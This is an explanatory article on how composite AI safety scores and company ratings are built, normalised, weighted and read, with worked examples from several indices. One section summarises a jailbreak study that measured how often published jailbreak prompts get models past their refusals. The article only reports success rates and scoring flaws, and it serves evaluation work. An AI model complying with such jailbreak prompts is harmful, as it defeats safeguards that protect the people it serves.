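# Composite Scores for AI Safety: How They Are Made, Sourced and Read

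## What a composite safety score is and what it means to source one

A composite safety score is a single grade or number for how safe or responsible an AI company or AI model is, which a rater makes by combining several measurements. Nonprofits, trade bodies, benchmark firms and software vendors all publish such scores. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies. It ranked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first of nine with a C+. Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI*, a vendor's ranking of models, gives Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 81/100. Both are headline scores, meaning the composite that a publisher shows first and that other people quote, mostly without its parts. Neither score shows what the rater measured, so the two could both be accurate and still be almost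 unrelated.

### Companies, policies and models

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, held three very different marks in late 2025. Superagent had its model Grok 4 at 79/100, a point above Claude Opus 4.1. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the company stood at a D. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave 16% to xAI's safety framework, the published policy in which a developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks.

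These marks do not conflict, because each rates something different. Superagent tested a model. The Future of Life Institute had experts judge a company's practices, from testing before release to protection for whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded a document.

A grade for a document does not apply to the company that wrote it. Stelling and colleagues grade each framework as written, so they may underrate a developer with strong internal practices and a thin framework, and overrate one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. They give xAI as an example of the latter. Its framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card (the document that reports a model's test results).

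A company's grade also doesn't show how safe each of its products is. Superagent's top ten includes five OpenAI models, with scores from 77 to 83, and a single grade for OpenAI could not tell a buyer which of them to pick. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the company grades do not certify how individual models perform in use. Model scores are not enough to grade a company either, because test prompts cannot reveal whether an employee can report a hazard without losing their job.

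Letter grades are easy to confuse because the same letter from two publishers may grade different kinds of thing. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, also awards letters from A to F, but it grades models and builds each letter from six sub-ratings, including one for "reputation". Some writers omit the letter. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described the company with the top grade, a C+, as "the safest AI company in the world".

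### How a rater builds a score

Statisticians developed the procedure for making composite scores long before anyone graded AI companies, mostly to rank countries. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which sets out ten steps. Every safety rater defines a concept, chooses indicators, gathers evidence, judges it, and then normalises, weights, combines and publishes the results, even if it doesn't document these steps.

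**Defining the concept.** The OECD warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured" and advises builders to start from what they want to measure, not from the data at hand. Superagent uses "safety" to mean readiness for production deployment, which it scores as the average of a model's resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that the model reads), its protection of data and its factual accuracy. Other raters use the same word for refusing dangerous requests, or for having a plan against human extinction. To check this step, a reader needs a written definition to compare with the score's name. Whether a score measures what it is named for is called its construct validity, and careful work at later steps cannot fix a failure at this one.

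**Choosing indicators.** An indicator is a single measured or judged item that feeds the composite, and a domain is a group of indicators with its own sub-score. The OECD criticizes many indices for mixing inputs with outputs, as when an index of innovation performance adds research spending to the number of new products. A safety score would do the same if it added the size of a safety team to the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. Readers need the list of indicators, the reason for each, and some account of what the rater left out. For instance, the Future of Life Institute states that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights from theft because they rarely disclose it.

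To check the evidence behind a composite score, the reader needs a source for every entry, with its version and date. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* calls for a summary table that includes the source and year of each indicator. Versions matter because policies change quickly. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, and Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026.

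Gaps in the data are harder to handle. A rater can leave a missing cell blank, score it as zero, or fill it with an estimated value, which the rater infers without a direct measurement or report. Most statistical methods for filling gaps assume that the gaps fall at random, given the other data. The OECD gives income surveys as a counterexample, because high earners are less likely to answer. Developers probably behave similarly, since a company with poor test results has a reason not to publish them. No statistical test can detect this pattern, so a rater should at least mark which values are estimates.

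**Judging** means turning the evidence into marks, whether a person or a machine does it. A rubric, the written rules for what earns which mark, makes this less arbitrary. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on disclosure, has about the smallest useful record of a judgement. Its first entry gives the question (what methods the developer uses to acquire its training data), a score of 0, and the reason, which is that no information was provided. Because the question and the reason are recorded, a reader who finds such a disclosure can dispute the score.

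**Normalising.** Indicators come in different units and point in different directions. On the Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, a low number is good; on Superagent's list a high one is. Normalisation puts them on one scale. The common min-max method subtracts the lowest value from each value, divides by the range and multiplies by 100:

normalised value = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

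Suppose attacks succeed against three models in 2%, 4% and 40% of attempts. If these rates are rescaled linearly so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0, the middle model gets 95. Removing the worst model from the comparison lowers the middle model's score from 95 to 0, although its behaviour has not changed. A reader therefore needs the raw values, the formula and the names of all the models compared.

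**Weighting and combining.** A weight is how much an indicator or domain counts. In the simplest composite the rater multiplies each normalised value by its weight and adds up the results:

composite = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Here each I is a normalised value and each w is its weight, and the weights sum to one. Equal weights are also a choice. Adding the values lets a high value on one indicator make up for a low value on another, which is called compensation. With equal weights, a model with 90 for privacy and 10 for resisting attacks averages 50, the same as a model with 50 on both. The geometric mean, which here is the square root of the product, would give the first model 30. Readers need the weights, the rule for combining the values and a justification for each, because it is not obvious that good privacy should excuse bad security.

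**Publishing.** The last step often converts the score to a letter grade. OpenAI's average in the Future of Life Institute's index fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade fell from C+ to C because the boundary between the two is 2.3. Google DeepMind's average fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Readers need the unrounded scores and the grade boundaries to see this. Margins of error would also help, but they are rare in AI measurement. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

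### Provenance and auditability

At these steps, the reader needs the score's provenance, which is the record of where each input came from, who or what judged it, and how it became the final score. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance more generally, covering the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data". The record should include people's roles. For example, SaferAI helped the technology company G42 write its safety framework, then ranked it third of twelve in its own assessment. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, so readers can decide how much it matters.

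A score is auditable if an outsider can use the record to trace it back to its inputs, recompute it and challenge it. Publishers tend to answer questions about auditability by pointing to a methodology page, which covers only part of it. A method is documented if the rater has written down the procedure. An input is sourced if a reader can trace its value to a document or a test run. A result is reproducible if another person who applies the method to the inputs gets the same score.

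Any of these can occur without the others. The Future of Life Institute documents its method and publishes its evidence at length, but it sets no fixed weights within a domain and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recompute Anthropic's 2.66. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of its tests on models, has a method and a full set of results. The company has a good reason to keep the test items private, since this keeps them out of training data, but outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests. Conversely, a spreadsheet can return the same total every time from entries that nobody can trace.

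Stelling and colleagues come closest to having all three. They publish their weights and, for each of 780 pairings of a company with a criterion, a score, the quotations behind it and their reasoning. Anyone can redo the arithmetic. The judgements are harder to reproduce because, as they admit, the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not sharp. But a reader who disagrees with a score can find the sentence in dispute and calculate how changing the score would affect the total.

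A sourced claim can still be false. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that official company reports are truthful because it cannot verify them. An auditor could trace an entry based on such a report all the way to a press release without learning whether the claim is true.

### Four ways of producing a score

The judging step separates the scores now in circulation, and it largely determines what sort of checking is possible.

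In an expert panel, specialists read a file of evidence and give grades, as the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers do. A panel can consider things that no formula anticipated, but the reviewers don't write down all of their reasoning.

A weighted rubric breaks the judgement into many small questions with fixed weights. Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria, each with a checklist and a scale from 0 to 100%. They give credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, so a company can earn marks for a danger threshold that is far too high to be useful.

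A test battery gives a model prompts or tasks and averages the results, as the Center for AI Safety does with six tests of high-risk behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a newer index of this kind, which combines five evaluations. The index gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest.

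A language model can also mark the answers, and is then called an LLM judge. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), an AI system marked each answer safe or unsafe and wrote an explanation. A human who could not see those marks then reviewed 226 of the answers, 5% of the total. The system flagged 91% of the answers the human considered unsafe, and the human agreed that 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. That is decent agreement, though it rests on one person's judgment and only 80 unsafe answers.

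The last two ways overlap a lot. For example, Scale AI, a data company that runs a leaderboard of model safety, uses a panel of LLM judges to mark the answers in its tests. A reader who sees "benchmark" on a score should still ask who or what marked the answers.

### Why publish one number at all

The most obvious reason to use a composite score is that full assessments are long. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of scoring rationale and suggestions, which hardly anyone choosing a supplier will read. A column of twelve percentages takes a few seconds to read. Artificial Analysis says its index should help users and decision-makers choose a model, and Superagent addresses people choosing one for a product. Without a composite, many of these readers would go by brand or price.

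A common scale also allows comparison between companies and over time. Stelling and colleagues add that when one developer already does something, its rivals can no longer call it impractical. They calculate that a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%.

A composite score can also put pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to make practices visible and comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That requires press coverage, and a grade is easier to report than an appendix. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the grades to summarize a long report in a few lines. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or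 dealings with regulators. This gives the strategy some support, but a company can respond by improving only its paperwork.

Statisticians have argued over composite scores for decades. The OECD quotes one account that divides them into two camps. Aggregators value a single summary figure, partly because it attracts the media and, through them, policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators because they find the weights used to combine them arbitrary. The OECD itself treats a composite as a way to start a discussion, though buyers and headline writers expect much more of it. Among AI researchers, Ulurmak and Kurban side with the non-aggregators and want capability, behaviour under attack and disclosure reported separately. Scale AI reports a risk score and, in brackets beside it, a score for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful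 ones. It does not combine the two scores, and it ranks models by risk alone.

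## What the mathematics of aggregation does to a ranking

A rater who decides to combine sub-scores has to choose a formula, and the formula alone can determine which system comes first. Suppose two AI systems have marks out of 100 for privacy, accuracy and resistance to attack. System A scores 90, 90 and 30, and system B scores 68 on all three. With equal weights, the simplest formulas are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

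geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

| Formula | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 68 | A |
| Geometric mean | 62.4 | 68 | B |
| Minimum | 30 | 68 | B |

### Compensation

The formulas differ in how far a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained on any indicator cancels a point lost on any other. A is 22 points ahead of B on privacy, 22 ahead on accuracy and 38 behind on resistance to attack, so its total is six points higher and its mean is two points higher. A's score for resistance to attack would have to fall to 24 for the two to tie.

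In a geometric mean, doubling one mark makes up for halving another, so a low mark pulls the score down more than it would in an arithmetic mean. A would need about 39 for resistance to attack, not 30, to match B. Adding one point to A's 30 raises its geometric mean by 0.69, while adding one to either of its 90s raises it by 0.23. In the arithmetic mean, a point on any of these marks adds 0.33. Because low marks reduce a geometric mean more, the OECD expects countries with low scores to prefer a linear formula, but it notes that a geometric one gives them more incentive to repair their weak points. AI developers who care about their rank would probably respond in the same way.

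In 2010, the United Nations switched to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by health, education and income. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains that the change was meant to limit how much a high score in one of these areas could offset a low score in another.

The minimum allows no compensation, but it depends only on the lowest mark, so a system with 30 on all three indicators would tie with A. If the lowest mark comes from a small or noisy test, that one test sets the score.

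Some raters take a middle course. HiveTrace, which runs a live leaderboard of safety filters, starts from the share of harmful content that a filter catches and the share of harmless content that it lets through. A filter that blocks everything gets 100% and 0%, which average 50%. HiveTrace instead uses the harmonic mean, which for two values is twice their product divided by their sum, so this filter scores zero. The leaderboard then takes harmonic means within each group of related tests and a geometric mean across groups. The harmonic mean penalizes low values more than the geometric mean does, and would give system A a score of 54.

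The right formula depends on what the score is for. An attacker can pick a system's weakest point, so there is good reason to keep a security rating close to the lowest domain score. An average makes more sense for everyday errors, because users meet them in proportion to how often they do each task. A publisher that says only that it "averages the domains" hasn't explained why an average suits the score's purpose.

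### Scores that depend on who else is rated

Min-max normalisation, which gives the lowest value in the group 0 and the highest 100, can also reverse an order. Let system A have raw values of 80 and 60 on two indicators, and system B 70 and 75. The rater normalises each indicator and takes the average. The result depends on which third system is in the comparison:

| Raw values of the third system | A normalised | B normalised | A's average | B's average |
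|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 50 | 100 and 40 | 87.5 and 100 | 70 | 93.75 |
| 60 and 0 | 100 and 80 | 50 and 100 | 90 | 75 |

B comes first in one comparison and A in the other, although neither system has changed. The third system comes last both times, with a normalised score of 0.

A and B change places because normalisation divides each indicator's scores by their range. A leads B by 10 raw points on one indicator, and B leads A by 15 on the other. When the third system scores 0 and 50, the ranges are 80 and 25, so A's lead becomes 12.5 normalised points and B's becomes 60. When it scores 60 and 0, the ranges are 20 and 75, and the leads become 50 and 20. The nominal weights are equal in both cases, but the weakest system's scores change the effective weights.

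A rater could exploit this by choosing which weak model to include, but the same effect is more likely to arise by accident, as new models join a leaderboard and developers retire old ones. Narrow ranges cause a related problem. If three models refuse 97%, 98% and 99% of dangerous requests, min-max normalisation turns these into 0, 50 and 100, so a difference that could be noise spans the entire scale.

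Two of the other methods in the OECD handbook, ranking and standardisation, don't solve this. Ranks depend on the group by definition. Standardisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and both figures come from the systems under comparison. Fixed reference points solve the problem because the rater decides in advance which raw values earn 0 and 100, and keeps these limits when new systems are added. The choice of limits is still a judgement, but readers can see it. Rubrics with a fixed scale for each criterion, such as the one Stelling and colleagues used for safety frameworks, avoid the problem in the same way.

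### Weights and influence

Paruolo and colleagues show that an indicator's influence on a composite score often differs greatly from its weight, though readers naturally take a weight of 20% to mean that the indicator accounts for a fifth of the result. Their example is a university dean who gives each member of staff marks for publications, teaching and administration, and averages the three with equal weights. They measure influence by R², the squared correlation between an indicator and the composite.

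Suppose the marks are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two marks have a variance of 1. R² is then 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others, so the dean has in practice ranked the staff mostly by publications. The dean can fix this by standardising the marks so that all three vary equally. But if teaching and administration are correlated at 0.7, each has an R² of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching now counts nearly three times as much as research, even though the index gives them equal weights.

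For real indices, where the relationships may not be straight lines, Paruolo and colleagues use a more general measure:

influence of indicator i = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

Here y is the composite, xᵢ is the indicator, V is the variance and E[y | xᵢ] is the average composite among cases with a given value of xᵢ. The ratio is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if we held that indicator fixed. It equals R² when the relationship between the indicator and the composite is linear. The ratios for correlated indicators can add up to more than one.

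They calculated this for six published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy had a weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%, but their influences were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.81. The four indicators were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave the same weight to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but holding the first fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, and holding the second fixed less than a tenth. Several of the index's components were negatively correlated, so they partly cancelled out.

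Changing the weights cannot always give indicators the influence that an index's publishers intended. For the Sustainable Society Index, Paruolo and colleagues found that weights of 16% for the use of resources and 41% for "sustainable world" would produce the intended influence. For four of the other indices, the calculation required at least one negative weight, so no sensible set of weights could have matched the declared relative importance of the indicators.

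Still, a gap between weight and influence can be justified. In a linear formula, the ratio of two weights determines how many points on one indicator make up for a point lost on another. The OECD stresses that weights in linear and geometric formulas express such trade-offs and do not measure importance. If every current model scores above 95 on a test for help with biological weapons, the test will hardly affect the ranking at any reasonable weight, but it would be foolish to drop it, because the next model might fail. It is a mistake, however, to tell readers that the weights show what drives the ranking.

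Correlation also leads to double counting. If two indicators measure the same thing, that thing counts in the composite with the sum of their weights. The usual remedy is to drop one indicator or reduce both weights, but a builder cannot tell from the correlation alone whether this is right. The OECD's example is an index of firms' readiness for electronic business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website were correlated at 0.88. These could be one fact measured twice or two stages of adoption that happen to go together, and the builder has to decide which from the concept behind the index. The layout of an index can also cause double counting. If all indicators have equal weights, a domain with ten indicators counts five times as much as a domain with two.

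### A composite that its author calls "descriptive only"

A safety study from 2026 shows several of these effects in one small table. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve language models with harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. An appendix offers a composite for readers who want one number. It is the geometric mean of four sub-scores:

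- the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed
- the share of confused replies, which neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply
- the rise in the success rate from plain requests to jailbreaks
- the gap between the success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Pal scales each sub-score by the min-max method so that the best of the twelve models gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

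Pal labels the result "descriptive only" because two of the four sub-scores, the jailbreak success rate and the rise in success, are correlated at 0.996, so the composite counts nearly the same measurement twice. The rise is the jailbreak success rate minus the success rate for plain requests. Plain requests succeeded less than 17% of the time for every model, and only about 2% of the time for several, so subtracting their rate leaves the order of the models almost unchanged.

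The scaling also makes a model's score depend on which other models are included. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 100, although 9.4% of the jailbreak attempts against it succeeded. The 100 means only that it was the best of the twelve models on every sub-score. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 0, because a geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero. The next lowest, Llama-3.2-1B, scores about 20. If Pal had left out Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B would have had the highest jailbreak success rate of the remaining models, at 65.6%, and its composite would have dropped to 0.

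The fourth sub-score has a different flaw. It is meant to catch uneven protection, but a model that complied with every request in both categories would have no gap and would get the maximum score.

These defects do not weaken Pal's main findings, which rest on the success rates. The paper reports those rates for every model, so a reader can ignore the composite or build a better one. If a commercial leaderboard used the same formula but published only the composite, its readers could not find the defects.

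### What voting theory implies for combined benchmarks

Combining test results resembles counting votes. Arrow's theorem shows that when there are three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings can always satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. The theorem does not support the broader claim, made by some writers, that no combined ranking can be sound.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which average the scores, from ordinal ones, which use only the order of the models on each task. A common ordinal method is the win rate, or how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

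The proof is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950. For three or more models, no ordinal method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking from any possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single task dictates the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on any other model.

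The win rate violates the last condition. An example from Zhang and Hardt compares three models on nine tasks, and the first two tie for the top place. Adding a fourth model doesn't change the relative order of the original three on any task. But the fourth model loses to the second on all nine tasks and to the first on only six, so the second model now has more wins than the first and holds the top place alone.

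Zhang and Hardt point out that the theorem does not apply to cardinal benchmarks. If a rater averages raw scores on fixed scales, a new model cannot change the order of two others, because their averages stay the same. But averaging assumes that points on different tests are comparable, for instance that a point of privacy is worth a point of accuracy. A rater who uses min-max normalisation within the group makes that assumption too, and a new model can then change the order of the others.

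One advantage of ordinal methods is that they ignore the size of the margins between models. A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's test data can raise its score on that benchmark a long way. An average counts the whole gain, while an ordinal ranking counts only the places the model climbs on that task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses this kind of training as equivalent to manipulating a vote.

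Zhang and Hardt also measured how fragile real benchmarks are. For seven cardinal benchmarks, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers with random ones and searched for the mix that disturbed the ranking most. Random answers add the same amount to every model's expected score, so this is equivalent to lowering a task's weight, and the experiment shows how far changing the weights can move a ranking. Rankings moved more when the tasks ranked the models more differently, with a correlation of 0.96 between this disagreement and the share of model pairs that changed order. The largest move by any model was 33% of the maximum possible on SuperGLUE, whose language tasks are similar to one another, and 86% on OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense.

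These are worst cases that the researchers searched for, and ordinary changes would have smaller effects. The benchmarks also measured ability, not safety. But a safety composite that combines jailbreak tests with privacy practices and whistleblower policies is varied on purpose, so its ranking probably depends heavily on the weights too.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) replies that the theorem concerns every possible combination of rankings, while real tests produce a limited set. The study compared models by majority, meaning that one model beats another if it does better on more of the metrics. This method can produce cycles. On formal logic questions, using a mixture of accuracy, speed and answer length, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. But across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and exam subjects, the majority method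 gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

Combining three measures of accuracy produced a consistent ranking in every case, while combining one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency did so in 81% of cases. Most of the comparisons involved only three to five models, and the patterns that guarantee consistency were rarer in larger groups, so a leaderboard of fifty models may produce a consistent ranking less often. Even so, there is a much stronger case for a single ranking based on several jailbreak tests than for one that mixes jailbreak tests with company policies.

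When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the rater can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Forty gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a clear winner, 18 gave a shortlist and one gave no useful answer. A buyer who needs a safe enough model could choose from a shortlist.

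### Whether one number can be defended

The economist Ravallion (2012), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, raises a more basic objection to "mashup indices", composites for which theory and practice offer little or no guidance on design. Their producers can set many "moving parts" almost freely. Ravallion accepts that such indices appeal because they give clear rankings and may reduce worries about errors in any one component, but their meaning and robustness are often unclear. He asks for clearer warnings to users and doubts that the indices add much to a "dashboard" that shows the components separately.

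No theory establishes how many points of whistleblower protection make up for a point of resistance to jailbreaks in an AI safety score. A price index, by comparison, has some basis for its weights, since they can reflect how much households spend on bread and on rent.

Defenders of composites generally concede that weights are value judgements. The OECD argues that the lack of objective weights is no reason to reject an index if its builders are open about the whole process and test the result. A dashboard still requires judgement. Someone picking one supplier from six columns of figures will weigh the columns somehow, probably without noticing, whereas critics can at least dispute published weights.

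The test that the OECD and the Joint Research Centre recommend is to rebuild the index many times with different choices. Their handbook suggests that builders:

1. include and exclude individual indicators
2. model the errors in the data, using what is known about their variance
3. fill gaps in the data by different methods
4. normalise in different ways, for example by min-max, standardisation or ranks
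5. use different weighting schemes, such as asking experts to divide a budget of points, or deriving weights from the data
6. combine the indicators by different formulas
7. vary the weights within a plausible range.

Uncertainty analysis shows how much the scores and ranks move across all these versions, so the publisher can print a range of ranks for each entry. Sensitivity analysis then finds which choices cause the movement by estimating how much the uncertainty would shrink if one source of it were removed. The handbook observed in 2008 that very few studies considered this uncertainty. The Joint Research Centre offers the COIN Tool, which carries out many of the handbook's recommendations and is meant for users of an index as well as its builders.

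Applied to the two systems from the start of this section, this test shows that their order depends on the weights and the formula. Let w be the weight on resistance to attack, with the rest divided between privacy and accuracy. A's weighted arithmetic mean is 90 − 60w and B's is always 68, so A leads whenever w is below 0.367. Equal weights put w at 0.333, just under that threshold. If every division of the weights is equally likely, A leads in 60% of cases on the arithmetic mean and in about 45% on the geometric mean. Now add a system C with scores of 60, 60 and 25. A and B both beat it on every indicator, so it comes third under any weights and all three formulas. An accurate table would list A and B as "first or second" and C as third. This is less tidy than a ranking from one to three, but it gives a buyer a firm reason to avoid C.

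Tests on real data give similarly mixed results. Gordienko and colleagues redrew the exam questions at random and recalculated the rankings that had been consistent. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples, on average, but the full order stayed the same in only 76%. A publisher could therefore be more confident about first place than about the order below it. HiveTrace warns that it publishes neither confidence intervals nor the sizes of its tests, so small differences in its ranking may mean nothing. Without those figures, readers can't tell which differences count as small.

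This defence requires weights that someone can vary, so it isn't available to a panel whose reviewers weigh the evidence at their own discretion, as the Future of Life Institute's do. Publishing the weights isn't enough either. Paruolo and colleagues quote a report by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others, which found that index builders often present their weights very openly but seldom spell out or justify the values behind them. Reweighting also can't account for a hazard that the rater never measured.

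## Weighted checklists and why company ratings disagree

SaferAI's ratings are the most detailed weighted checklist for AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marks twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and gives a rationale for every mark. Readers can use these to work out why another careful rating put the same companies in a different order.

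### How SaferAI turns a document into a percentage

The criteria adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it expects them to lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements trigger action
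- risk treatment: what safeguards it promises, and how it will check that they work
- risk governance: who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to separate a bare mention from no mention. A commitment that says "we will" scores higher than one that says "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension unequally, using their own judgment of what matters most. For some criteria a company can reach the same goal by different routes, such as testing its models itself or having outsiders do it, and only the higher-scoring route counts.

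One researcher gave the first marks for three dimensions, and another gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the marks until few disagreements remained. This makes the marks more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two people working separately would have agreed.

One criterion asks whether a company has set a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, at least in words. The checklist wants a clear statement for every type of risk and accepts a scenario in place of a number. Three companies show how the marks work:

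- Meta gets 75%. For each type of risk, its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
- xAI gets 50%. It gives figures for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no tolerance for losing control of an AI system.
- Google DeepMind gets 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and it declines to set a tolerance for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

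A reader can dispute these marks. Meta lists the outcomes it wants to prevent but doesn't state how much risk of them it would accept, so a strict scorer might have given 25%. Part of this gap is covered by the next criterion, which is a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. No company scores above 10% on it.

A table hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows how the marks add up. It contains SaferAI's criteria and weights for risk identification, with marks for five companies as of July 2025. Anthropic's total comes from these steps:

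known risks = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30

unknown risks = 0

method of risk modelling = 0.7 × 50 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 25 = 40.25

risk modelling = 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 40.25 + 0.2 × 25 = 41.1

risk identification = 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41.1 = 28.4

Risk modelling means working out the steps by which an AI system could cause a particular harm. In its overall mark, the 50 is for publishing risk models and the 25 is for having outsiders validate them. The table rounds the result to 28%, and the same calculation reproduces the other four companies' totals. The dimension has a weight of one quarter, so it adds about seven points to Anthropic's overall score.

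### The results and some loose ends

In the paper, Anthropic comes first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 has 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere is last with 8%. No company scores above 10% for looking for types of risk nobody has listed yet, and all twelve get 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside testers report.

First place depends on the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on risk identification (32% to 26%) and risk analysis (28% to 21%), but lower on risk treatment (38% to 41%) and governance (35% to 49%). OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally.

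Because SaferAI publishes so much, readers can also find mistakes. G42's score for internal audit is 25% in the summary of the governance results but 10% in the detailed discussion. For risk analysis, Meta has the highest score in the text, at 30%, but OpenAI has the highest in the table, at 28%.

A third problem is that the "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company with the best existing provision on every criterion, is too low by the paper's own definition. The ceiling for risk analysis is 28%, exactly OpenAI's score. But on one criterion in that dimension, about security thresholds, G42 got 90% and OpenAI 10%, so the ceiling should be higher. The overall ceiling should also be higher, because it is the average of the four dimension ceilings. This doesn't change the ranking of the companies, but it affects the claim about how much they could improve by copying one another.

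The percentages also go out of date quickly. SaferAI revised its ratings site in July 2026, but the paper covers frameworks from 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the policy in the paper with version 3.0, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that version 3.1 followed within six weeks.

### Simpler checklists

The Foundation Model Transparency Index from Stanford CRFM uses 100 yes-or-no indicators instead of a scale. They cover what a developer discloses about its data, its model and how people use the model, and each yes earns one point. Scorers don't have to choose between 25% and 50%, but they must still decide how much detail is enough for a yes. The Stanford team shows developers their draft scores, which developers can contest with evidence.

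For the 2024 edition, developers also submitted reports about themselves. On average, each disclosed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, and the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58. In 2025 it fell to 40. The Stanford team reads this as a decline in transparency, but the two averages aren't directly comparable, because the team had also introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. One of the added companies, xAI, tied for the lowest score, 14.

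A short checklist often gives the same score to several of the things it rates. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 language models for use in German public administration. Most of the benchmark tests the models on tasks such as summarizing documents, but one part scores transparency with 21 questions about documentation. Eight models tied for third place on this part. If each answer earns one point or none, only 22 totals are possible, so 39 models must produce ties. A tie like this is less misleading than a ranking based on decimals, and a public office can choose among the eight on other grounds, such as accuracy or energy use.

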